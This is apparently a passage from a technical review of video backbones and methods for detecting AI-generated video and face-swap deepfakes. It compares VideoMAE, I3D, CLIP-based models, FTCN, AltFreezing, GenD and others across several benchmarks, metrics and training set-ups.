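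The readout should have the same design for each backbone, but not necessarily the same training settings. A learning rate that suits VideoMAE's features may not suit X-CLIP's, so each detector's settings should get an equal amount of tuning on a separate set of clips. Testing each backbone both frozen and fine-tuned would show whether their ranking depends on fine-tuning, and repeating each run several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

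Most importantly, all three should be tested on unseen generators. A rerun could leave out one generator at a time, including all of its modes, train on the rest, and report AUC as well as accuracy. If VideoMAE still led, that would be much better evidence for choosing it than 97% on generators included in its training data.

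## How the rankings change between benchmarks

VideoMAE's lead in *VGMShield* has not held up consistently on larger collections of generated video. Each of the three families has come first in at least one later test: VideoMAE on GenVideo, the CLIP-based UniFormerV2 on the closed-source generators of AIGVDBench, and I3D when Cui and colleagues retrained five video networks on three generators. These tests have many networks in common but differ in the fake videos used for training, the training settings, the starting weights and the performance measure.

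### Four benchmarks and one retraining

GenVideo, by Chen and colleagues, is the oldest of the four. Its training set has about 1.05 million fakes from ten generators and 1.21 million real clips. Its test set has 8,588 fakes from ten other sources and 10,000 real clips from MSR-VTT, an older collection of captioned web video. Chen and colleagues compute average precision for each source and then average the ten figures, so the 56 clips from Sora count as much as the 1,400 from LaVie.

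*GenVidBench* (Ni, Yan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind X-CLIP) contains 6.78 million clips. Its training and test sets differ in their generators, real footage and prompts. A smaller version with 143,000 clips uses four generators for training (Pika, VideoCrafter2, ModelScope and Text2Video-Zero) and four for testing (MuseV, Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), Mora and CogVideo). The full version adds OpenSora to the training set and 315 clips from Sora and Kling to the test set.

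On AIGVDBench, Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on Open-Sora 2.0 and tested them on 20 open-source sets of clips and 11 that they call closed-source. The closed-source label is loose, since the group includes an early version of Open-Sora. More importantly, the closed-source clips came from official demonstrations, community posts and similar places, with no restriction on content or resolution, so they don't match the real clips the way the open-source fakes do.

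*CoCoVideo* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the datasets, has 1,000 fakes made with each of 13 commercial generators, including Veo 3 Fast and Kling 2.5 Turbo. Every fake has the same first frame and caption as a real clip of about five seconds. The training and test clips seem to come from the same 13 generators, so the main test is easier than a cross-generator test.

Cui and colleagues retrained existing detectors as baselines for their new readout. They used the open-source part of AIGVDBench and the smaller GenVidBench. In AIGVDBench, the fake training videos came from Open-Sora, CogVideoX1.5 and EasyAnimate.

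Scores in the table are percentages. In the fine-tuning column, "probably" marks an inference from the training set-up. A dash means there is no figure.

| Test | Training generators | Frames | Whole network fine-tuned | Metric | 3D convolutional | Masked autoencoder | CLIP-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenVideo | 10 | – | Yes | AP | – | VideoMAE 94.5 | X-CLIP 86.8, CLIP frame by frame 91.5 |
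| GenVidBench, full | 5 | 8 | Probably | Accuracy | I3D 60.2, SlowFast 70.1 | – | UniFormerV2 65.3 |
| GenVidBench, full | 5 | 8 | Probably | AUC | I3D 84.1, SlowFast 88.7 | – | UniFormerV2 96.7 |
| GenVidBench, 143k | 4 | 8 | Probably | Accuracy | I3D 46.0, SlowFast 40.6, X3D 68.5 | – | UniFormerV2 55.2 |
| AIGVDBench, open | 1 | 8 | Probably | AUC | I3D 83.0, SlowFast 78.9, X3D 84.1 | VideoMAE 74.5 | UniFormerV2 83.3 |
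| AIGVDBench, closed | 1 | 8 | Probably | AUC | I3D 61.2, SlowFast 62.7, X3D 66.0 | VideoMAE 57.7 | UniFormerV2 87.1 |
| CoCoVideo | 13 | 16 | Probably | AUC | 3D ResNeXt 88.2 | VideoMAE 89.3 | – |
| AIGVDBench, open, retrained by Cui and colleagues | 3 | 16 for VideoMAE | Yes | AUC | I3D 92.9, SlowFast 92.7 | VideoMAE 88.3 | UniFormerV2 76.5 |
| GenVidBench, 143k, retrained by Cui and colleagues | 4 | 16 for VideoMAE | Yes | AUC | I3D 92.8, SlowFast 93.0 | VideoMAE 88.6 | UniFormerV2 69.9 |

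UniFormerV2's rank changes the most among the three families. It is the best video classifier on AIGVDBench's closed generators but the worst of the five that Cui and colleagues retrained. X-CLIP has results only on GenVideo, and it connects frames so differently from UniFormerV2 that neither model's score is a good guide to the other's.

MViTv2, a video transformer outside the three families, changes rank even more. It ranks first of eleven networks on the smaller GenVidBench, with 83.3% accuracy, and last of ten video classifiers on AIGVDBench's open generators, with an AUC of 66.2%.

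### Number and choice of training generators

The choice of training generators can matter as much as their number, although adding more should help. Chen and colleagues trained X-CLIP on all ten GenVideo generators and then on three of them separately. Average precision was 86.8% with all ten, 78.3% with Pika alone, 71.5% with OpenSora alone and 88.8% with SEINE alone, even though SEINE contributed fewer than 25,000 of the million fakes.

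The apparent advantage of training X-CLIP on SEINE alone rather than the full set depends on the 56 Sora clips. Without Sora, both average about 89%. The full set also gave higher recall (84% against 72%), so these results don't support training on only one generator. But when a benchmark uses one training generator, X-CLIP's results can vary widely depending on which generator the designers choose.

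The choice of training generators also changes the ranking of the detectors. Chen and colleagues built CLIP versions of two face-forgery detectors, FTCN and MINTIME, and trained them with the same learning rate and number of epochs as X-CLIP. When trained on all ten generators, both beat X-CLIP, at about 92%. When trained on SEINE or Pika alone, X-CLIP beat both. When trained on OpenSora alone, MINTIME led X-CLIP by 11 points and FTCN came well behind.

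Ni and colleagues found a similar spread with VideoSwin, another video transformer. They trained it on one GenVidBench generator at a time and tested it on all eight. Its average accuracy on the other seven generators was 71% after training on SVD and 51% after training on ModelScope.

How useful a generator's fakes are for training a detector seems to depend partly on how they differ from real video in ordinary picture quality. Ma and colleagues scored all 31 sets of AIGVDBench fakes with VBench, a suite of automatic quality measures, and Open-Sora's had the lowest imaging quality. Detectors trained on Open-Sora's fakes tended to have more trouble with cleaner fakes.

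On Jimeng, the ByteDance generator with the highest aesthetic score in the benchmark, I3D had an AUC of 27.5% and VideoMAE 31.9%, so both usually ranked a fake as more real than a genuine clip. The detectors may have partly learned to treat poor picture quality as a sign of a fake, though other differences between the Jimeng and genuine clips could also explain the result.

Ma and colleagues then trained detectors on fakes from other generators. When the training fakes were high quality, the trend often reversed, and better-looking test fakes became easier to detect. They conclude that the resemblance between training and test fakes matters more than quality. The best training generator also depended on the detector. RepVideo was best for I3D, but not for UnivFD, which uses a frozen CLIP model, or for DeCoF, which looks for inconsistencies between frames. A benchmark that uses only one training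 generator therefore favors some backbones over others.

The AIGVDBench ranking changed considerably when Cui and colleagues added two generators to the training data. Compared with Ma and colleagues' results on the same 20 test sets, AUC rose by 14 points for VideoMAE and SlowFast, 10 for I3D and 4 for TimeSformer, but fell by 7 for UniFormerV2. Cui and colleagues also changed other training settings, so these differences can't be attributed to the extra generators alone.

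Five of the 20 test sets come from the same three generators as the training data, in one input mode or another. Without those five, I3D scores 91.8% and VideoMAE 88.4%, so I3D's lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 3.4.

The mix of test clips also affects the gap between models. In Ma and colleagues' results, I3D beat VideoMAE by 2.3 points on text-to-video clips (80.8% against 78.5%) and by 21.5 points on image-to-video clips (89.1% against 67.6%). Most of I3D's overall advantage therefore comes from the six image-to-video sets among the 20 test sets. On a benchmark with only text-to-video clips, the two models would have scored almost the same.

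### Training settings

Detectors within one benchmark don't always get the same training. On GenVideo, Chen and colleagues trained VideoMAE for 30 passes over the data with a starting learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but fine-tuned CLIP and X-CLIP for 10 passes at 10⁻⁶. Even with two scheduled cuts, VideoMAE's learning rate summed over the whole run is about 20 times that of the other two. A large CLIP model may well need gentler training, but the difference makes it hard to tell whether X-CLIP's 86.8% is close to the best it can do.

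The problem looks worse for the versions in which only a classifier was trained on the pretrained features. CLIP's average precision was 44.8% and X-CLIP's was 61.3%, after 30 passes over the training data with a learning rate that also started at 10⁻⁶. Cui and colleagues train their new layers at 10⁻³, which is a thousand times higher. The GenVideo classifiers may not have learned enough, so these two scores are poor evidence about what frozen CLIP features contain.

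The clearest reversal comes from the results of Cui and colleagues, because the training and test videos stay the same. These are the AUCs with the standard readouts:

| Backbone | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| I3D | 83.6 | 92.9 |
| SlowFast | 82.4 | 92.7 |

VideoMAE beats I3D by 6 points when the backbones are frozen but trails it by almost 5 when they are fine-tuned. The frozen I3D is the version built on ResNet-50, and the fine-tuned one may be a different version.

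The networks' pretraining plausibly explains this pattern. After training on actions, I3D's filters mostly encode appearance, so it has more to gain from fine-tuning on forgery data. The pattern also resolves some of the apparent conflict with *VGMShield*, where VideoMAE beat I3D but both were frozen.

Fine-tuning can also hurt performance. UniFormerV2 stayed below 80% whether Cui and colleagues trained all its weights or only a small correction to them, but it did better with a frozen backbone and a somewhat larger classifier. They suspect that fine-tuning made it fit the spatial fingerprints of the training generators. If so, its low rank in their table reflects one way of training it, and other settings might avoid the problem.

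The loss function can matter even more than the choice between two backbones. Feng and colleagues trained a small 3D network, R3D-18, on CoCoVideo in two ways. Ordinary real-or-fake training gave an AUC of 86.5%, which is below VideoMAE's 89.3%. They then made use of the fact that each fake has a real partner with the same first frame. The extra loss was

L_pair = average over pairs of max(0, s)

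where s is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a real clip and its fake partner, taken from a separate small projection head. (The general formula has an adjustable margin; this is what it reduces to at the setting they used.) The loss penalises any positive similarity, so the network has to find what differs between two clips that show nearly the same thing. With a weight of 0.35 on this loss and 0.65 on the usual one, AUC rose to 95.5%. That gain of 9 points came with no change to the backbone, while VideoMAE and 3D ResNeXt differ by only about 1 point on the same benchmark.

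The choice of frames also matters. For AIGVDBench, Ma and colleagues sampled 32 frames from the first 128 of each clip, then gave the detectors only the first eight of those. In a clip of at least 128 frames at 24 frames per second, those eight cover little more than the first second. VideoMAE therefore had four time steps instead of its usual eight, and I3D had an eighth of the frames it normally trains on.

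### Checkpoints

Two networks with the same name may differ in size or starting weights. Ni and colleagues used the small version of MViTv2 on the full GenVidBench, where it scored 80.5%, and the base version on the smaller one, where it scored 83.3%. Because the model size changed along with the dataset, the higher score doesn't show that MViTv2 learns better from less data. They also kept the default settings of MMAction2, an action-recognition library, whose default recipes for training on Kinetics don't necessarily start from weights already trained on Kinetics. For VideoMAE, it is also unclear whether the starting weights came from masked pretraining alone or were then fine-tuned on labeled data.

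Ni and colleagues report an AUC of 96.7% for UniFormerV2 on the full version of GenVidBench, while Cui and colleagues report 69.9% on the smaller version, although almost all the test clips are the same. The gap hints at how large the combined effect of differences in setup can be. The full version has over a hundred times as many training fakes, the training settings differ, and Cui and colleagues average their result over generators. The starting weights may also differ, but none of these benchmarks varies them while holding everything else fixed, so there is no good estimate of how much of the 27-point gap they explain.

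### Accuracy and AUC

I3D was 46% accurate on the smaller GenVidBench, which is worse than random guessing. It labelled 94% of the real clips correctly but caught only 8% of the SVD and MuseV fakes. Cui and colleagues retrained I3D using the same training and test split and reached an AUC of 92.8%.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Suppose that, at its threshold, a detector flags a share f of the real clips and catches a share t of the fakes. A caught fake always outranks an unflagged real clip, and a missed fake always ranks below a flagged real clip. The order of the other pairs is unknown. The AUC must therefore satisfy

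t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For I3D on SVD, f is 0.06 and t is 0.083, so the AUC could be anything from about 8% to 94%. Cui and colleagues' I3D had an AUC of 87.2% on SVD, which is inside that range. We can't tell from the first I3D's accuracy whether it ranked the clips badly or ranked them quite well but had a badly placed threshold.

The mix of real and fake clips makes the accuracy even harder to interpret. Four of every five test clips are fake, so a detector that called everything fake would score 80%. Of the eleven networks that Ni and colleagues tested on the smaller version, only MViTv2 scored higher. I3D's balanced accuracy comes to 64%, which is poor but better than chance.

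The difference between 46% and 92.8% can't be attributed to the metric alone, because the two I3Ds were trained separately. The full GenVidBench offers a cleaner comparison, since Ni and colleagues report both measures for the same trained networks. TimeSformer has higher accuracy than UniFormerV2 (71.5% against 65.3%) but a much lower AUC (76.7% against 96.7%). UniFormerV2 was better at ranking fake clips above real ones, but its threshold for calling a clip fake was much too high. It flagged only about 0.5% of real clips and missed most of the fakes from several generators, whereas TimeSformer flagged 28% of real clips.

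Smaller reversals also occur between metrics on the same benchmark. On GenVideo, frame-by-frame CLIP caught more fakes than VideoMAE (91% against 88%), but it flagged many more real clips as fake and had lower average precision. On CoCoVideo, VideoMAE led 3D ResNeXt by 1.1 points on AUC but trailed it by 0.9 points on accuracy.

AUC is the better measure for comparing backbones, but it can overstate how well a detector works in practice, because users have to set the threshold before the new fakes arrive. If scores shift from one generator to the next, a detector with a high AUC on each generator can still miss most of the fakes from some of them, as UniFormerV2 did.

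### From CoCoVideo to other datasets

After training the networks on commercial fakes, Feng and colleagues also tested them on five other datasets. Two of these, GVD and GVF, are older and have only fakes in their test sets, so accuracy on them is the share of fakes caught. GenBuster includes videos from earlier versions of some of the generators used in CoCoVideo.

| Accuracy on | 3D ResNeXt | VideoMAE |
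|---|---|---|
| GVD (fakes only) | 45.2 | 46.4 |
| GVF (fakes only) | 33.8 | 29.7 |
| GenVideo | 35.2 | 27.2 |
| GenVidBench, training generators | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| GenBuster | 35.8 | 68.2 |

Neither family performs well overall. 3D ResNeXt is ahead on three datasets and VideoMAE on two. The only large success is VideoMAE's on GenBuster, whose fake videos come from generators related to those used in training.

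On GenVideo, Feng and colleagues report both accuracy and F1, which together determine how many real and fake clips each network classified correctly. VideoMAE caught about 57% of the fakes but labelled only about 2% of the real clips correctly. 3D ResNeXt caught 43% of the fakes and labelled 28% of the real clips correctly. By the inequality above, the AUC is at most 58% for VideoMAE and 60% for 3D ResNeXt, so neither would have performed well at any threshold.

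Feng and colleagues attribute their detector's low F1 on GenVideo to short fake clips, which they had to pad to 16 frames by repeating the last frame. Padding can't explain why the two plain networks labelled real clips as fake, because those clips last ten seconds or more. CoCoVideo's real training clips all came from one collection, chosen for high quality, while GenVideo's real test clips date from 2016. The networks may have taken a common shortcut by learning what real footage looks like in that collection and treating other footage as fake. This could happen even though CoCoVideo matches its real and fake clips more carefully than most datasets do.

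Results also vary a lot between generators within CoCoVideo. VideoMAE has a higher AUC than 3D ResNeXt on eight of the 13 generators, but its AUC on Kling 2.5 Turbo is only 62.9%, compared with 84.5% for 3D ResNeXt. Excluding Kling would raise VideoMAE's average lead from 1 point to 3, so the lead depends too much on one generator to be a sound basis for choosing a backbone.

### The two video networks that held up on closed generators

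Eight of the ten video classifiers that Ma and colleagues tested had AUCs 9 to 22 points lower on closed generators than on open ones. The other two improved, TimeSformer from 81.5% to 86.5% and UniFormerV2 from 83.3% to 87.1%.

Image pretraining may not explain why TimeSformer and UniFormerV2 did better than I3D, VideoSwin and TSM. TimeSformer usually starts from a transformer trained on labelled photographs, and UniFormerV2 starts from CLIP, so both might have learned general features of real pictures that a network trained only on video lacks. But the usual versions of I3D, VideoSwin and TSM also start from image classifiers. If Ma and colleagues used those versions, the three models had AUCs of only 61.2%, 52.5% and 56.1% on closed generators despite image pretraining.

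The results better fit a narrower explanation, that detectors do well when they keep most of a standard transformer trained on images and fine-tune it. TimeSformer and UniFormerV2 both do this, as does Effort, the lightly fine-tuned CLIP detector, which scored highest at 94.1%. VideoMAE is also a standard transformer, but it learned from video alone and scored 57.7%. UnivFD uses CLIP's image transformer but leaves it frozen, and it scored 65.3%. However, this explanation came after the results and rests on a handful of networks that differ in many other ways. A direct test would train TimeSformer twice with the same settings, starting once from weights learned on photographs and once from weights learned on video alone.

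Ma and colleagues have a different explanation, which is that TimeSformer, UniFormerV2 and Effort all do better on text-to-video clips than on other kinds, and most of the closed-source clips are text-to-video. Doing well on text-to-video may be necessary for doing well on closed generators, but it isn't enough. DeCoF had almost the same AUC as UniFormerV2 on open text-to-video clips (85.7% against 85.9%) but fell to 72.9% on closed generators. One version of ForgeLens, another CLIP-based image detector, did better than both on open text-to-video clips, at 87.8%, but fell to 76.9% on closed generators.

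How the closed-source clips were collected could also have affected the results. Ma and colleagues found that CLIP's features group these clips by generator but group the open-source clips by content. They suggest that unmatched content may make some fakes easier to separate from real video. On Jimeng, UniFormerV2 had an AUC of 97.6% and I3D had 27.5%, so the Jimeng clips evidently differed strongly from the real ones in some way, and the two networks responded to that difference in opposite ways. The difference might be a trace of synthesis, or it might be one of style or resolution.

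Cui and colleagues did not test on closed generators, so their retraining can't resolve this. But UniFormerV2's drop to 76.5% on open generators is a reason to treat the 87.1% as the result of a particular training run, and to repeat that run before relying on the figure.

### Image detectors and multimodal models

Image detectors are strong competitors to video backbones, but their rankings are no more stable across benchmarks. In this table of AUCs, the first two columns come from Ma and colleagues and the last two from Cui and colleagues. The NPR detector uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels, which upsampling can disturb.

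| Detector | AIGVDBench, open | AIGVDBench, closed | AIGVDBench, open, retrained | GenVidBench, 143k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 87.5 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 79.1 |
| UnivFD | 85.7 | 65.3 | 90.0 | 78.8 |
| NPR | 68.8 | 52.4 | 89.9 | 50.3 |
| I3D, for comparison | 83.0 | 61.2 | 92.9 | 92.8 |

Training settings also affect scores. When Ma and colleagues trained ForgeLens on a smaller dataset with more passes, its AUC on closed generators rose from 76.9% to 85.0%. NPR gained 21 points on the open generators when Cui and colleagues retrained it on three generators instead of one.

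On GenVidBench, Effort struggles with generators that animate frames from real videos. Its AUC is 66% on MuseV and 56% on SVD, compared with 97% or more on CogVideo and Mora, which start from text. I3D does much better on MuseV and SVD, as might be expected of a video backbone, since the early frames of such clips can look almost genuine. However, DDA, an image detector trained on closely matched real and synthetic images, scores about the same as I3D (91.7% on MuseV and 87.4% on SVD), so the individual frames must contain usable evidence that Effort misses.

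Multimodal language models, which can answer questions about video frames in words, did badly without special training. Ma and colleagues asked eleven of them whether each clip was real or generated. On open generators, their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. LLaVA-v1.5 scored exactly 50% on every generator. The models gave verdicts without probabilities, so there is no AUC to compare with the other detectors. All eleven are far less capable than the multimodal models of late 2026, which could do better.

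DeepSeek-VL2 seemed to be an exception, with 75% accuracy on closed generators. Ma and colleagues checked this by rewording the question for 200 clips from the Luma generator and their real counterparts. The model called every fake real when asked for an open-ended explanation, and called every real clip fake when asked to pick which quality factors had influenced its judgement. Accuracy was just under 50% both times. Whatever the reason for the original 75%, the model's answers depend too much on the wording to be of much use as evidence.

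A multimodal model can also assist an ordinary detector. CoCoDetect, the full system of Feng and colleagues, uses only the 3D network's score when that network's confidence is above 0.9 or below 0.1. It sends other clips to LLaVA-NeXT-Video to check whether the motion and the scene are plausible, and combines the two scores. In one example, the language model detected a suspension bridge that the generator had turned into a chimney. Over the whole test set, this step raised accuracy from 88.9% to 90.7% and AUC from 95.5% to 95.9%, much smaller gains than those from the paired loss.

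Fine-tuning makes a larger difference. *VidGuard-R1* (2025) trains Qwen-VL, an open multimodal model, with group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers for each clip, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards are designed to make the model focus on faults over time and on how complex the clip was to generate. After further training on existing benchmarks, its accuracy was above 95%, far higher than that of the zero-shot models in AIGVDBench. Those models were tested on different clips and had no detection training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison would fine-tune I3D, VideoMAE and Qwen-VL on the same fake videos and test them on clips from generators absent from their training data.

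## Face swaps and talking heads

In a face swap or a reenactment, most of the frame is genuine footage, so a detector that averages its features over the whole frame mostly averages features of genuine footage. Detectors therefore usually find the face and crop to it first. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) take 32 evenly spaced frames, align the largest face in each, widen the box around it by a factor of 1.3 and resize the result to 224 × 224 pixels. Cropping also preserves much more detail. Shrinking a whole 1,080-pixel-high frame to a height of 224 pixels would reduce a 200-pixel face to about 41 pixels, whereas this crop leaves it at about 172.

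Face swaps often leave two kinds of trace. The forger has to paste the new face into the old frame, which can leave a blending edge, a faint change in colour or sharpness around the face. Most forgery methods also alter each frame separately, so the face may flicker or jitter (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, *Exploring Temporal Coherence for More General Video Face Forgery Detection*, 2021). Some faults develop more slowly, such as a mole that fades. Talking heads are closer to generated video, since the software may render the whole picture and leave no seam around the face.

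Most of the detectors below are trained on FaceForensics++ (FF++), a 2019 collection of 1,000 real videos and 4,000 fakes made with four methods. Two of these, Deepfakes and FaceSwap, replace the face. The other two, Face2Face and NeuralTextures, change its expression or mouth movements. A cross-dataset test evaluates the detector on a different collection, which usually changes the forgery method, the people and the recording conditions at once.

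### FTCN: filters that only span time

Zheng and colleagues noticed that the features of an ordinary 3D network grouped FF++ fakes by forgery method, even though its training labels were only real and fake. It had apparently learned each method's spatial fingerprint, which would not help with a new method. Their detector, FTCN (fully temporal convolutional network), starts from a 3D ResNet-50 and shrinks every filter to a single pixel in height and width. For one input channel, the output is

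y(t, r, c) = b + Σᵢ W(i) · x(t + i, r, c)

FTCN's first layer compares each pixel only with itself over five frames, so it can learn to respond to a flicker but not to an edge within a frame. The network still uses some spatial information, because its max-pooling layers keep the largest response in each small area. At the end, it averages over the frame, and a one-layer transformer compares the 16 remaining time steps to detect slower changes.

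Zheng and colleagues trained several variants on Face2Face fakes alone. These are their average AUCs on the other three methods in FF++:

| Network | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-50 | 87.0 |
| 3D ResNet-50 without temporal filters | 70.2 |
| 3D ResNet-50, reduced to FTCN's size | 86.1 |
| FTCN without the transformer | 96.6 |
| FTCN without the transformer, pixels shuffled | 94.3 |
| FTCN with the transformer | 98.6 |

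The shuffled version rearranges the pixels of every frame in the same random order. This destroys the picture but preserves how each pixel changes over time, and it lowers the score by only about 2 points. FTCN must therefore rely mostly on these changes. The number of frames mattered more. Without the transformer, FTCN averaged 83.6% with 8 frames, 95.2% with 16 and 97.2% with 64, so benchmarks that give every detector eight frames, as AIGVDBench does, may underrate networks of this kind.

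### AltFreezing: training space and time in turn

Removing spatial filters also removes useful evidence, particularly when forgers produce smoother video by generating several frames together. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *AltFreezing for More General Video Face Forgery Detection*, keep the spatial filters of the 3D ResNet-50 and change how it trains. They argue that spatial faults are usually easier to learn, so a normally trained network relies on them and makes little use of changes over time.

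This ResNet has factorised filters, which makes it easy to divide the weights into a spatial group θ_S and a temporal group θ_T. With learning rate α and loss L, training repeats this cycle:

- For 20 steps, θ_T ← θ_T − α ∂L/∂θ_T, with θ_S frozen.
- For one step, θ_S ← θ_S − α ∂L/∂θ_S, with θ_T frozen.

Layers that span neither space nor time, such as 1 × 1 × 1 convolutions, train throughout.

On Celeb-DF v2, a set of face swaps made from YouTube videos, alternate freezing raised AUC from 81.8% to 86.4%. The gain is sensitive to the freezing ratio, with AUC reaching only 83.4% at 10:1 and 82.1% at 30:1. Wang, Bao and colleagues compared these ratios on Celeb-DF v2 itself, so 86.4% is probably a little optimistic.

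Training on artificial fakes added another 3 points. Some of these fakes drop or repeat frames of a real clip, which creates only temporal faults. Others blend part of one real clip into another, using the same mask in every frame, which leaves a seam but no flicker. Blending each frame independently, as training methods for image detectors do, lowered AUC to 78.6%.

A further test used clips with only one kind of fault, none of which the networks had trained on:

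| AUC (%) on | FTCN | 3D ResNet-50 | AltFreezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped or repeated frames | 74.8 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| Blended regions | 75.8 | 71.5 | 84.5 |

FTCN was designed to detect temporal faults, but it did slightly worse on them than the plain 3D network. This is probably because a dropped frame makes objects jump sideways, and comparing neighbouring pixels helps to recognise a jump. FTCN may be good at detecting flicker in place but not at detecting broken motion.

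### Masked pretraining on faces

Cai, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *MARLIN*, adapted VideoMAE to faces. Software first labels the eyes, nose, mouth, hair, skin and background. MARLIN then hides the facial features and hair before it hides any skin or background, until 90% of the tokens are gone. It also trains a discriminator, a small network that tries to tell rebuilt patches from true ones. The autoencoder's loss is

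L = L_recon + λ L_adv

where L_recon is the reconstruction error, L_adv falls as the rebuilt patches look more genuine to the discriminator, and λ sets the balance between them. The second term could be useful for forensics, because squared error alone rewards smooth guesses.

MARLIN's published detection result comes from training and testing on heavily compressed FF++ videos. Its AUC was 93.1%, compared with 90.8% for VideoMAE and 93.2% for I3D. Cai and colleagues pretrained VideoMAE on the same face videos as MARLIN, so the 2-point gain over VideoMAE reflects MARLIN's new masks and loss. The comparison doesn't show how much pretraining on faces helps compared with general video. MARLIN also still depended on labelled clips, and its AUC fell to 74.6% with a tenth of the labelled training data. These scores don't show how well MARLIN would do on another dataset.

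FS-VFM, a more recent model, addresses that problem using still images. Wang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Scalable Face Security Vision Foundation Model for Deepfake, Diffusion, and Spoofing Detection* (2025) that MARLIN's masks leave too little facial detail visible. FS-VFM hides one whole region, such as the nose, and an equal proportion of every other region. The model has to infer the nose from the rest of the face, but it can fill the smaller gaps from the visible parts of the same region. A second loss brings the features of the masked face close to those of the complete face.

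FS-VFM and several other image transformers were fine-tuned on FF++ with identical settings, then tested on five other datasets. Among the base-sized models, one that started from random weights averaged 66.2%. CLIP, a masked autoencoder and DINO, all pretrained on general images, averaged between 79% and 81%, so the pretraining task made little difference among these three. FS-VFM averaged 89.6%, and its large version averaged 91.8%.

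Pretraining on faces doesn't explain this gain by itself. FS-VFM used about 3 million face images, while two other face models, FaRL and MCF, used 20 million each and averaged only 79.7% and 78.5%. The masks and the second loss are more likely causes. It is unclear whether the same approach would improve a video autoencoder.

### GenD: three image encoders, one recipe

Yermakov and colleagues tested how little of an image encoder a detector needs to change. Their method, GenD, takes the large version of CLIP, Perception Encoder or DINOv3 and freezes almost everything. It trains a linear classifier and the layer normalisation steps, which rescale the features at many points in the network:

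y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a token's features, and γ and β are learned. Training changes only about 0.03% of the 304 million parameters.

The loss adds two terms to ordinary real-or-fake training:

L = L_CE + a · E‖z₁ − z₂‖² + b · log E exp(−2‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

L_CE is the usual classification loss, and z₁ and z₂ are the features of two images, scaled to length 1. The first average E is over pairs with the same label and pulls their features together, while the second is over all pairs and spreads the features out. For CLIP, the weights are a = 0.1 and b = 0.5.

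After training on FF++, the detectors had these average AUCs on 14 other datasets:

| Trained parts | CLIP | Perception Encoder | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 76.0 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| Classifier and layer normalisation | 90.3 | 91.0 | 91.3 |
| The same, with the extra losses (GenD) | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |

The choice of encoder changes GenD's average by 0.4 points, while training the normalisation steps adds 14 to 20 points. Full fine-tuning overfitted quickly. The encoders differ more on individual datasets. On Celeb-DF++, which has 22 forgery methods, Perception Encoder reached 89.5% and DINOv3 reached 83.5%. On KoDF, a Korean dataset, DINOv3 did better, with 89.7% to Perception Encoder's 85.1%.

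GenD scores each frame separately and averages the results. Yermakov and colleagues also tried an attention layer that compares the frames' class tokens, but it did not noticeably improve performance. This is weak evidence against using motion, because each token summarises a whole face and may not preserve a small jitter.

*Generalizing Deepfake Video Detection with Plug-and-Play* (2024) instead adds small 3D convolutions to a pretrained image model. It also trains on real frames blended with warped copies of themselves, to imitate facial features that drift from frame to frame. With a CLIP backbone it reached 94.7% on Celeb-DF v2, almost the same as GenD's 94.6% with CLIP. Single frames may contain enough evidence to detect the older face swaps in that dataset.

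Pairing every fake in the training set with its real source video also helped. Yermakov and colleagues compared paired sets with equally large sets that had no pairs, and the models trained without pairs overfitted sooner and had lower AUCs on validation clips. Matching real and fake scenes leaves the model fewer shortcuts to learn, which fits the gain that Feng and colleagues got from paired clips of generated video.

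### Locating vulnerable patches

*Vulnerability-Aware Spatio-Temporal Learning for Generalizable Deepfake Video Detection* (Nguyen et al., 2025) introduces FakeSTormer, a method that trains a video transformer without any fakes from FF++. It blends each real video with an altered copy of itself, keeping the blending settings fixed throughout the clip and smoothing the movement of facial landmarks so that the seam changes only subtly from frame to frame.

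Because the software made the blend, it also knows where the traces should be. It gives each patch a vulnerability value B(t), which reflects how exposed the patch is to blending traces at frame t. The target for changes over time is

D(t) = |B(t) − B(t − 1)|

If a patch has values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, the changes are 0.5 and 0.1. The method standardises these values before training. One part of the network learns to predict this map of changes, another estimates the strength of spatial traces in each frame, and a third decides whether the clip is real or fake. The backbone is a modified TimeSformer with separate summary tokens for space and time, intended to keep either kind of evidence from dominating the other.

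Nguyen and colleagues also trained a plain 3D ResNet and a plain TimeSformer from random weights on the same data. This is one of the few direct comparisons between convolution and attention on faces. Trained on fakes from a single FF++ method, neither network averaged above 70% on five other datasets. Trained on self-blended videos, the 3D ResNet averaged 77.5% and TimeSformer 83.4%. Convolution was expected to need less data, but the blending software makes new fakes at every training step, which may have cancelled that advantage.

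The complete FakeSTormer averaged 85.9% on the same five datasets, 2.5 points more than the plain TimeSformer. Most of its performance therefore seems to come from the artificial fakes and the backbone, and less from locating vulnerable patches.

### Scores on the common test sets

The table gives video-level AUCs in per cent. All the detectors used real videos from the lightly compressed version of FF++. DFD is a Google dataset filmed with 28 actors, and DFDC comes from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. The figures for Effort and GenD are from tests by Yermakov and colleagues, and FTCN's DFD score is from Wang, Bao and colleagues.

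| Detector | Backbone | Training fakes | Celeb-DF v2 | DFD | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN | 3D ResNet-50, temporal filters only | FF++ | 86.9 | 94.4 | 74.0 (preview) |
| AltFreezing | 3D ResNet-50 | FF++ and altered real clips | 89.5 | 98.5 | – |
| FakeSTormer | TimeSformer | Self-blended clips | 92.4 | 98.5 | 74.6 |
| FS-VFM, large | Image transformer pretrained on faces | FF++ | 95.2 | – | 87.7 |
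| Effort | CLIP | FF++ | 93.2 | 95.2 | 85.4 |
| GenD | CLIP | FF++ | 94.6 | 96.4 | 86.4 |
| GenD | Perception Encoder | FF++ | 95.0 | 96.8 | 82.2 |
| GenD | DINOv3 | FF++ | 92.5 | 96.2 | 85.6 |

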